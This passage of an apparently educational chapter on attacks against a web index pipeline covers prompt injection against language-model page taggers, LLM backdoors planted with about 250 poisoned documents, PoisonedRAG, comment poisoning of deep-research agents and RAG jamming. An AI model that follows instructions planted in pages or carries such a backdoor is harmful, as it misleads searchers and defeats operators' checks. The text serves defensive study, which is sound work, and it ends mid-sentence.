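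The obvious strategy is greedy: always make the change that lowers the score most. But a change that looks best now can lead to a dead end, while two changes that do little separately may work well together. Lo Re and colleagues therefore tried three search methods that keep other options open:

- Beam search keeps the three best versions of the page at each step and tries further changes on all of them.
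- Simulated annealing tries changes at random and sometimes accepts one that makes the score worse, though less and less often as it goes on.
- Monte Carlo tree search tries out whole sequences of changes and spends more of its effort on the promising ones.

Beam search needed only about three changes per page, but finding them took roughly 100 queries when the detector used all the features. An earlier greedy attack, *Raze to the Ground*, made about 22 changes with 36 queries. Simulated annealing was the quickest, at 8 to 11 queries and about five seconds per page.

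Small changes to a phishing page can be enough to mislead a classifier. The random forest gave one such page a 12% chance of being legitimate, mostly because many of its links led nowhere. After beam search replaced the suspicious links with harmless-looking ones and added some internal links, that estimate rose to about 82%.

The abstract gives a "detection rate" for Zenodo of 0.80 before the attack and 0.05 after it. For δPhish the two figures are 0.82 and 0.03. In the body of the paper, however, all four are average scores. If 20 pages each score 0.05, the detector catches none of them. If one page scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is still 0.05, but the detector catches 5%. The attack is clearly strong either way, but a threat model shouldn't use these figures as the share of pages caught.

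Limiting the number of queries weakened some of the attacks. With only 36 queries against the random forest, beam search lowered the average score to about 0.4, just below the usual threshold of 0.5, under which a page is classed as honest. Monte Carlo tree search almost never got that low. The limit hardly affected simulated annealing, which needed fewer queries.

Attackers can also design pages using a different model from the one they are targeting. Pages that Lo Re and colleagues designed to fool one model often fooled another. Logistic regression using only HTML features was the easiest to fool this way, and it was fooled about 98% of the time. A deep neural network was the hardest to fool. Pages designed against a convolutional neural network fooled the deep network 34% of the time in one setting and 49% in another.

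The researchers also tested whether anomaly detectors, which flag pages that look unusual, could catch what the phishing detectors missed. Two standard anomaly detectors missed about three quarters of the pages produced by the new search methods. The one with fewer false alarms still wrongly flagged 7% of normal pages on Zenodo. At that rate, the invented index would flag 68,600 legitimate pages a day, seven times as many as its spam filter does now.

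How much of this applies to a search engine depends on what outsiders can see. Lo Re and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not reveal their scores. A spammer who tests pages on a commercial search engine usually learns only whether a page shows up, and may wait days to find out. An open pipeline is much more exposed. If the operator publishes a tagger that anyone can run, the spammer can test pages on their own computer, see every score and make as many queries as they like. The operator doesn't see these tests, only the finished page.

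### Wording that lifts a page for a query

To reach the first page of results, a spammer's page has to outscore the page in tenth place rather than pass a fixed threshold, so the score it needs depends on the competing pages. Early rankers relied heavily on counting query words, so spammers repeated those words. Neural rankers, which are language models that process the query and page together and output a relevance score, are harder to fool by repetition alone. But they have still learned which wording tends to go with relevance, and an attacker can put that wording on an irrelevant page.

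Embedding-based retrieval has a similar weakness. The system computes an embedding for each page in advance and another for the query when it arrives. It then returns the pages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. It usually measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A hypothetical page has four sentences of general shoe advertising. Its similarity to the query "best waterproof hiking boots" is 0.50, and the page in tenth place has 0.70. For simplicity, the four sentences have the same embedding, and a page's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. If the spammer adds one sentence that repeats the query, the similarity rises to 0.65. A second such sentence raises it to 0.76, which puts the page in the top ten even though it contains no new information about boots.

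Many systems split pages into passages and compute an embedding for each one, which can make the attack easier. In the same example, a passage containing only the copied query would have a similarity of 1, because the four advertising sentences would no longer lower it.

Real embedding models do more than take an average of a page's sentences, so attackers have to search for wording that works, much as they do with phishing detectors. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which word swap raises the score most. Without a copy, they can make small edits and watch the page's rank, or practise on a similar model. When competing pages have nearly equal scores, replacing one word with a synonym may change their order. The advantage may not last, because if enough rivals copy the trick, the score needed for tenth place goes up.

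The page must still persuade somebody, which limits how strange its wording can be. The attacker has more freedom when the page is meant only for a language model that answers from retrieved documents, because no customer sees the wording. If the attacker wants the model to retrieve and repeat a false claim, the attack is index poisoning. In the Open Web Index, the attacker may first have to get the page into the roughly 1% of pages that receive an embedding.

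Rewording a page to rank better isn't always an attack. If the shop in Graz adds "waterproof" because its boots are waterproof, the page becomes a better answer to the query. The ranking's integrity suffers when a page rises without becoming more useful to the person searching. There is no single correct tag to check this against, so the operator has to ask people to compare the results.

### Text that gives a tagger a different task

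When the tagger is a language model, attackers can also use prompt injection. The model's input contains both the operator's instruction, such as to choose one of fifteen topics, and the text of the page, and the model may follow instructions in either.

Spammers have long hidden keywords on their pages, for instance in text the same colour as the background, but these only alter a score. In the filter worked by hand, a hidden honest word lowers the score by 1.10, just as a visible one would, and the three spam words still add their 8.99. Injected text may instead replace the task. If a page tells the tagger to answer "honest" and the model follows the instruction, the spam words no longer affect the answer. If the model doesn't follow it, the instruction may have no effect or even make the page look more suspicious.

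An attacker who hides keywords therefore has to add more of them the worse the page is. In the hand-worked filter, a page with six of the spam words instead of three would score 14.08, and the spammer would need 13 honest words instead of five. An injected instruction that works could be the same length for both pages.

Prompt injection may also affect pages other than the attacker's own. To save money, an operator might have the model label twenty pages at once. Hidden keywords on one page should not change the filter's scores for the others, but an attacker could inject an instruction to label the other nineteen as spam. The shopkeeper who wants a rival's page flagged would then only need to get a page into the same batch as the rival's, though that might take luck or many attempts.

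The possible damage depends on what the operator does with the model's answer. If the pipeline rejects any answer other than one of fifteen topic labels, the injection can do little more than produce a wrong topic. But if the tagger also writes a summary for another language model, it may pass the attacker's instruction on to that model.

Removing text that visitors can't see would stop some of these attacks and remove hidden keywords. But an instruction also works in visible text, such as a long footer that hardly anyone reads. High accuracy on ordinary websites, which Bozzolan and colleagues found for some tasks, doesn't measure how often a model will follow instructions in a page.

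A language-model tagger that never follows instructions in a page can still be misled by the page's content. If an adult site words its page like a children's colouring site, the tagger may accept this false evidence just as a simpler classifier would. A tagger that does follow instructions in a page can also mislabel it when no attack is intended. For example, a security blog might quote an injected instruction to warn its readers, and the tagger might follow it.

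## Integrity of training data and of the index

Poisoning changes the operator's model or data, whereas an evasive page leaves both unchanged. Security researchers use the word for two different attacks. Suppose a spammer sells a worthless spray for waterproofing leather boots. In training-data poisoning, the spammer could slip pages praising the spray into the spam filter's training set with the label "honest", so that the next version of the filter learns to accept them. In index poisoning, which changes no model, the spammer could publish a false claim that a language model finds and repeats when somebody asks how to waterproof boots.

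| | Training-data poisoning | Index poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A way to get pages or labels into the training set | A way to get text into the searchable collection |
| Delay before it works | Until the operator next trains the model | Until the crawler fetches the page and the indexer adds it |
| How long it lasts | Until the operator retrains without the bad examples | Until the operator removes or corrects the document |
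| Repair | Find the examples, retrain, then tag the affected pages again | Find the document and delete it, along with any copies |

Training-data poisoning usually takes longer to repair than index poisoning. An operator can quickly remove a poisoned page from the index once someone has identified it. But if a poisoned filter ran on the hypothetical index for 30 days, it would tag 30 million pages, and retraining the filter wouldn't correct those tags. The operator would have to run the new filter over all of those pages and send corrections to every search engine that had downloaded the old tags.

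### How outsiders' labels get into a training set

Outsiders may supply the page in a training example, its label or both. The shopkeeper's false reports become labels if the operator trains on them. Clicks also become labels if a search engine treats each one as a sign that a result was relevant, and anyone can click on results or write a program to do it. Crowd workers, whom operators pay a small sum for each page they label, may guess labels to save time or accept bribes from spammers.

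The spam filter example worked by hand earlier shows how many bad labels an attacker might need. Suppose the filter's training set has 1,000 spam pages and 49,000 honest ones. Each of the three spam words appears in 200 of the spam pages (20%) and 490 of the honest pages (1%), so a page with all three scores 5.10, as before.

A spammer who can only add pages would need about 2,300 pages that contain all three words and are labelled "honest" to bring that score below 0. If the same 200 spam pages contain all three words, a spammer who can change existing labels needs to relabel only about 160 of them as "honest". Each changed label removes a spam example as well as adding an honest one, and spam examples are scarce. An operator should therefore be more careful with a channel that can overturn labels, such as appeals from site owners, than with one that only adds pages. Once the filter has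 retrained, it will pass any page whose only evidence of spam is those three words, including pages by spammers who had no part in the attack.

Random labelling errors do less damage than this, but they still matter. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026), a preprint without peer review, tested classifiers that sort news articles into four topics. Giving 10% of the training articles random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 8.01%. Random forests were generally less affected by random errors, but the random forest's accuracy fell by 13.68% when an attacker mislabelled the articles that were easiest for a stand-in model to classify. An operator who tests a filter only against random errors could easily pick the model that does worse against a deliberate attack. However, 10% of a training set of up to 15,000 articles is as many as 1,500 labels,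 which is a lot for one outsider to control.

### Content that changes after the list is published

Many training sets are only lists of addresses with a label or caption for each. Whoever wants to train on one has to download the content from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the gap between the two steps:

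1. A maintainer collects images and captions from the web and publishes the addresses and captions. The images stay where they are, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright.
2. Some of the domains on the list expire when their owners stop paying for them.
3. The attacker buys one of these domains and puts different images at the old addresses.
4. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

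Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to alter the list or know when somebody will download it, since they control the domain for as long as they pay for it.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset examined by buying expired domains for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which lists about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Older lists were generally more exposed, but on the day COYO-700M was released, domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images. Collecting that list had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired in the meantime.

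The attack does harm only if people still download these lists. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They returned an error message to every request instead.

They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. Because the attacker couldn't change the captions, they chose addresses whose captions already suited the attack. In one test, the trained model mislabelled a chosen image 60% of the time. In another, the attack made an image safety filter label a chosen image as unsuitable for work more than 90% of the time. A search engine with such a filter could hide an honest shop's photographs from schools.

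Curlie's topic labels have the same weakness. If an engineer trained a topic classifier on the sites that Curlie lists under footwear, the casino pages on the boot shop's old domain would become examples of footwear, even if nobody intended to poison the data.

The maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a checksum that nobody can feasibly match with a different file. The downloader then discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include such hashes. But websites also change their files for innocent reasons, such as resizing an image. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched. Checking hashes would therefore have discarded more than half of the images still online, even though Carlini and colleagues looked for split-view poisoning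 in use and did not find it.

### Edits timed just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so an attacker can't count on a false edit staying in place. But developers who train on Wikipedia usually work from a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that its operators make on the 1st and 20th of each month. An attacker can make a false edit just before the snapshot, and undoing it afterwards doesn't remove it from the copy. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

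The attacker needs to know when the snapshot program will reach a particular article. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a fairly steady speed, and Wikipedia publishes the starting time. The attacker can therefore estimate when the program will arrive by adding the time it took to reach the article in the last snapshot to the new starting time. If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on hiking boots at 9:20, and the new one begins at 2:00, the program should reach the article at about 11:20. The attacker makes the edit shortly before then, because volunteers might undo an earlier edit and a later one would miss the snapshot.

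These predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. Past records showed that roughly a third of the edits volunteers undid had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. The attacker would need accounts and well-timed edits but wouldn't have to buy anything. The researchers based the estimate on timing records and made no edits themselves. They expect Wikipedia's editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%.

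Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions tend to have more predictable snapshots. Non-English datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so a language detector or topic classifier for a small language could be more exposed than its English counterpart.

If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, the amount of vandalism in the snapshot would fall to about a fifth of its current level. When volunteers catch a bad edit, they undo it within five minutes about half the time and within a day about 90% of the time. The delay helps only with errors that somebody notices, and an attacker could choose articles that few people watch.

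### How many documents a language model needs

The hand-worked filter learns from proportions. If the operator doubled the number of pages of each kind in the training set, the spammer would need twice as many poisoned pages to have the same effect. Earlier studies of language models likewise assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Even a very small percentage of a large model's training text is a lot of text.

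Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off, as in the street-sign classifier.

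The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues tested a very simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after the trigger. They chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and taught models during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, more specific dataset) to comply with harmful requests. In these tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. But no experiment taught a model to give a page the wrong tag. A tagger that labels any page containing a secret phrase as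 honest would be valuable to spammers, and these results don't show how many poisoned documents it would take to produce one. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours need more.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, though more training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this in models that write computer commands. At 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survived three later stages of clean training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never showed the behaviour. Before the later stages, they scored within one point of clean models on standard benchmarks, so an operator who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed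 anything wrong. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, about 600 times its share of the text used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model, and a second way of writing the poison produced a much weaker backdoor.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a contrasting result, in which clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor that the attacker had planted during fine-tuning. The two studies differ in the models, triggers, behaviour and stage of the attack, so it is hard to say which difference explains the contrast. An operator who downloads a language model and fine-tunes it as a tagger shouldn't assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

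### What quality filters let through

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real attacker has to get them past the crawler and the filters that developers use to discard low-quality text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed by posting comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming anyone, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl.

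Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. But most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Both estimates are optimistic for the attacker because they don't account for comments that sites refuse or moderators delete.

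The filters passed 5.5% of poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so the low pass rate for poisoned pages is little evidence that the filters detect poison. They check features such as length, repetition, language and general quality, and a planted comment of about 37 words rarely changes whether a page passes. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This removed poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

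An attacker who gets data into the training set isn't guaranteed much influence over the model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models learned this bias. Fine-tuning on clean data then weakened it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

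Poisoned text is already present in public web data. Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages use tools that feed crawlers false or meaningless text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 documents in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published training set for language models. One tool generates computer code, and 66.5% of its samples contained made-up facts or faulty logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a standard filter for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. For another kind of output, a small change in punctuation raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

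It is misleading to compare the 564 documents with the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas these tools mostly produce unrelated errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that such text gets through, but not that any model has learned something false from it.

Filters designed to find poison have also done badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones in a set of maths problems, then tried several anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. Most of the combinations found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed more than half of the poisoned examples. These were well written and on topic, which left the filters little to detect. A search engine faces the same difficulty with a fluent, relevant page that is false.

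### A false text that the system retrieves and believes

Index poisoning can take effect without any model training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted text must meet to change a retrieval-augmented system's answer. The system must retrieve the text among the top few results for the question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must produce the attacker's answer when given that text (the generation condition).

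A planted text must be retrieved and must change the model's answer, and these requirements can conflict. A text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. A false claim could change the model's answer but may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to change the answer. They planted five such texts per question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved the top five texts for each question. The table compares the full attack with each part alone, using a retriever whose internals the attacker did not know.

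| Planted text | Natural Questions: planted texts retrieved | Natural Questions: attacks that worked | HotpotQA: planted texts retrieved | HotpotQA: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Both parts | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the false claims worked well without the added question, presumably because they already resembled the questions closely enough to be retrieved. An attacker who writes plainly about the subject may therefore meet the retrieval condition without trying to. On a third dataset, which Microsoft collected from web pages, the full attack worked 91% of the time.

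These success rates are now mostly of historical interest, since the tests used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because five texts were planted and only five were retrieved, so the model was usually given almost nothing else. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) criticises PoisonedRAG for this set-up and argues that the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer.

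If that is right, protection depends on how many good pages compete for the same question, and a large index offers little protection by itself. Many legitimate pages explain how to waterproof boots, and a spammer would have to displace most of them. But hardly anyone except the seller may have written about the worthless spray, so a question that names it could easily return only the seller's pages.

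Zou and colleagues also assumed that the planted texts were already in the collection. On the open web, an attacker first has to get a page crawled and indexed, and a new page from an unknown site may rank very low.

### A sentence added to a page that already ranks

An attacker can avoid having to get their own page ranked by adding text to someone else's page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines this attack on deep-research agents, which are programs that split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with sources. The attacker can't predict the searches, but the same forum threads tend to come up for many questions on a topic, so the attacker posts a comment in one of those threads recommending their product. The researchers call this Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning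 (WARP).

In a test, three open-source agents searched the web through Google to answer 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages of user-generated content, mainly on Reddit, made up 16.7% to 23.4% of the URLs they retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that came up for more than one question.

The researchers did not post anything. Their software, GeoStorm, intercepted the search results on their way to the agent. Whenever the chosen page appeared, GeoStorm added about 13 words promoting an invented product to the page's snippet in the search results. If the page didn't appear, nothing happened. The results for one chosen page per topic were:

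| Agent | Runs in which the agent received the added text | Reports naming the product, among those runs | Reports naming the product, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the attacker's content. In the full results, this range is the share of reports that name the product once the agent has received the text. Over all runs, the attack succeeded in 22–37% of cases, which is still high for a 13-word text.

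Success varied widely by topic. Once the text reached the agent, an invented roadside assistance service got into 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency got into 0% to 30%. The researchers suspect that the language model is more likely to treat unknown cryptocurrencies as dubious. They also tested adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, instead of 13 words to a snippet. Among runs that received the text, the rates were similar, at 30% to 53%.

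Because GeoStorm adds the text after retrieval, the experiment can't show how often a real comment would be retrieved. The comment would have to get past the forum's moderators, and the search engine would have to crawl the thread again and index the new version. In the main experiment, the search engine would also have to choose the comment's 13 words for a snippet that normally has about 25, out of a thread that may contain a thousand. The researchers describe placing the text at the end as conservative, which is reasonable for complete threads, but in a snippet the main difficulty is appearing at all. If one comment in ten made it into the snippet, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 3%.

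The choice of pages also helped the attack. The researchers picked the pages that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier runs on the same questions. An attacker can find these pages by running an open-source agent, but would have to guess more with a commercial one. The researchers did not attack any commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, but they did count the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's, so the two products may differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

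After an early draft became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that people were already trying to plant such comments, and changed their rules. Their account doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded. The researchers then ran another simulation with 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM received the added text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a non-existent compound for 10%.

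Filtering out unnatural-sounding text would not have helped. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three standard detectors, which flag text that a language model predicts poorly. The snippets with the added sentences were on average more predictable than ordinary Reddit posts, so such a filter would tend to remove honest users' comments and keep the advertisement.

### Classifiers that look up their examples

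Training-data poisoning and index poisoning overlap in classifiers that retrieve similar labelled examples for each decision instead of learning from them once. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for network traffic. It fetches past records that resemble a new connection, and a language model uses their labels to decide whether the connection is an attack. If somebody plants attack records labelled "benign", the classifier can start making mistakes immediately, without retraining.

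The planted records still look like attacks, which a defender can check for. Apurba and colleagues move a record down the ranking if its content is closer to the typical record of another label than to that of its own label. With this and two other checks, the classifier kept its normal performance when 1% of the records were poisoned, and 57% of that performance when 30% were poisoned. However, its normal performance was poor, with an average F1 score of 0.27 in a test where a conventional classifier reached 0.68. The results may therefore not carry over to a system that works well.

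A page tagger could work the same way, by showing a language model the pages from a labelled collection that are most similar to the one being tagged. If a spammer got a few pages about the boot spray labelled "honest" in that collection, the tagger might accept the next such page within minutes. The operator could undo this by correcting the labels. Retraining the language model would not help, because the tagger would keep retrieving the same mislabelled examples.

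## Availability of the pipeline and of honest pages

The spammer with the boot spray wanted people to find and believe a false page. Other attackers want something to stop working. Their attacks damage availability, and the loss can take three forms:

- The service stops or slows down for everyone.
- A filter makes so many mistakes that the operator can no longer use it.
- Searchers can no longer find particular honest pages, although everything else works.

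An operator will usually notice within minutes that a service has stopped. But if one shop's page disappears from the results, the shop may be the only one to notice, and it can't see why.

### Endless sites and floods of pages

A crawler finds new pages by following links, so a site that creates a new page for every link can keep it busy forever. An online calendar with a "next month" link may do this by accident. In a deliberate crawler trap, a program generates each page when the crawler requests it and adds links to more pages that don't exist yet. If every page has ten such links, there are a million pages six links below the first one, which is a full day's intake for the invented index. The trap's owner doesn't have to store any of them. The crawler can limit how many pages it takes from each site, but a low limit also leaves out pages from large honest sites, such as library catalogues.

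Site owners also use traps to defend themselves. Some of the people who feed false text to AI companies' crawlers want to waste the crawlers' time as well as spoil the data. In *The dark corners of open science*, Ioannidis, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025) describe running Zenodo, a large research repository, and warn that aggressive data harvesting threatens to take repositories down. The crawler is the attacker in a repository's threat model, where the asset is the server, but in a search engine's threat model the trap is an attack on the crawler's capacity. A site owner can spare well-behaved crawlers by marking the trap as off limits in robots.txt, so that it catches only crawlers that ignore the file.

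Ioannidis and colleagues also report rapid growth in AI-generated content, which makes it easier to flood a pipeline. Suppose spammers add a million generated pages a day to the invented index's normal intake. If the operator can process only one million of the two million and picks them at random, it misses half the honest pages, 490,000 a day. It also lets in 25,500 spam pages a day instead of 1,000, even though the filter still catches 95% of the spam it scores. A more accurate filter would stop more of that spam but wouldn't recover the missing honest pages, because each spam page has used up capacity by the time the filter scores it. An address-only classifier could reject some of the spam before it uses that capacity.

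### Inputs that cost a model extra work

An attacker needs fewer pages if each one takes a model a long time to process. Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Some exploit how language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A familiar word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar string may become many. The paper that introduced sponge examples shows a 16-letter word that became 4 tokens and a meaningless string of the same length that became 16. Many language models compare each token with every token in the input, including itself, so 4 tokens need 16 comparisons and 16 tokens need 256.

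In the researchers' tests on language models, sponge examples used up to 26 times as much energy as ordinary text and took up to 30 times as long. They also attacked Microsoft's online translation service, using only its response times as a guide. With inputs of 50 characters, they raised the response time from about one millisecond to six seconds. They sent one text at a time, so the test doesn't show how much such an attack would affect other customers.

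If 1% of the pages in the invented index took a language-model tagger 30 times as long as normal to process, the total work would rise by 29%. The operator could stop processing any page that takes too long, but that would also leave some honest pages untagged. Honest pages can split into many tokens too, for example when they are in a language that was rare in the model's training data.

Attackers can also target the hardware. Some chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, and an input that produces fewer zeros reduces the saving. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a 2025 survey, covers such attacks on several types of model. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack to the training stage. Their poisoned models used more energy on every input, which almost cancelled the benefit of the chips. The attacker has to control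 part of the training, which could happen if the operator outsources it.

Attackers can also add cost by targeting reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025) hid decoy problems in outside text that such models read while answering a question. On three sets of questions, the models produced 13, 46 and 12 times as many reasoning tokens, yet their answers remained correct. The operator would pay for the extra tokens, and the reader might notice a delay.

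### A filter that flags too much

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for rating risks to machine-learning systems, also gives extra computation as its example of an availability problem. But even a filter that responds instantly is unusable if it makes too many errors.

Suppose an attacker raises the share of honest pages that the invented index wrongly flags from 1% to 5%. The filter now flags 49,000 honest pages a day, and only about 28% of flagged pages are spam. If the operator considers a wrongly flagged page as bad as a spam page that gets through, the damaged filter makes 50,000 errors a day, compared with 20,000 missed spam pages if there were no filter. The filter becomes worse than no filter once it flags about 1.9% of honest pages, so the attacker only has to double its normal false positive rate. The attacker may want the operator to switch the filter off, which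 would let in 20 times as much spam as before.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives. The attacker can send mail but can't choose its label, so the attack messages enter the training set as spam. Those labels are correct, but the messages do damage because they contain ordinary words, which the filter learns to treat as signs of spam.

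SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (honest) to 1 (spam). If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of honest messages that do, the score is roughly:

s / (s + h)

In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 honest messages, the word "itinerary" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 honest ones, so its score is 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.68. The same attack barely changes the score of a common word that appears in half of all messages, from 0.500 to 0.505. The attack therefore does most of its damage through less common words.

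The experiments fit this explanation. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary with 98,568 words, because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of honest mail. The 1% understates the attacker's share of the training data, because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of messages, the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, so an operator who checked message sizes would probably have noticed it.

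The recent tests on news classifiers also found that deliberately wrong labels lowered accuracy, but there the attacker mislabelled 10% of the training articles.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds after the attack. This kept honest mail from being labelled as spam, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure". Users would have had to sort it themselves, so the filter was still of little use.

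### Honest pages that searchers no longer find

A rival of the boot shop gains little from a broken filter, which could hurt both shops, and would prefer to make only the boot shop's page disappear. Nelson and colleagues tested a version of their attack with this aim. In their example, a contractor sends spam containing competitors' names and products so that the filter learns to block the competitors' bids.

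The researchers used 300 attack messages against a training set of 5,000, which is 6%, although the paper gives it as 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed that message's label in 60% of cases. The researchers also tested a defence that measures how each message affects the filter before training on it. The defence had caught every message in the broader attack, but it couldn't tell the targeted ones from ordinary spam, because they mainly affected how the filter would classify a message that had not arrived yet.

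Other attacks use a search engine's own rules to harm honest pages. Search engines treat links as recommendations, and some site owners buy links in bulk to rank higher. If an engine demotes pages that benefit from bought links, a rival can buy links to an honest shop's page to get it demoted, and the engine can't easily tell who paid. If the engine ignores bought links instead, this attack fails, but shops that buy links for themselves then risk only the money they spent, which weakens the deterrent against cheating.

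False reports can do harm even if reviewers eventually reject them. Suppose an engine hides any page that receives 20 reports, and reviewers need three days to check it. A rival who sends 20 false reports just before the boot shop's annual sale can hide the page for the whole sale, even though the page would still be available for 99.2% of the year.

False takedown notices exploit US copyright law, which protects a search engine from damages if it promptly removes a link after a valid complaint. The safest course for the engine is therefore often to remove the link before checking the complaint. In November 2023, Google sued two men in US federal court, alleging that they had filed thousands of false copyright notices to get competitors' pages removed from its search results.

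Marketers disagree about how much a rival can influence answers from AI systems. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, Jordan Parkes of ZeroClick Labs says competitors "can't really de-rank you in ChatGPT" but can damage a brand's reputation. Charlie Terry, who runs a marketing agency, thinks an established brand's reputation is also difficult to damage, because AI models draw on many sources. Digiday reports no tests of either claim. Laboratory experiments suggest that one planted document can stop a system from answering a question, even when the system has also retrieved good sources.

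### Documents that stop a system from answering

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses the term "jamming" for an attack that makes a system refuse to answer. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. Readers can check a false answer against other sources, but a refusal contains no claim to check. Language models also refuse questions often enough that a refusal caused by an attack looks normal.

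The attacker plants one "blocker" document for each question. Like the false texts in PoisonedRAG, it has two parts: a copy of the question, and text meant to make the model decline. Shafran and colleagues produced that second part in three ways:

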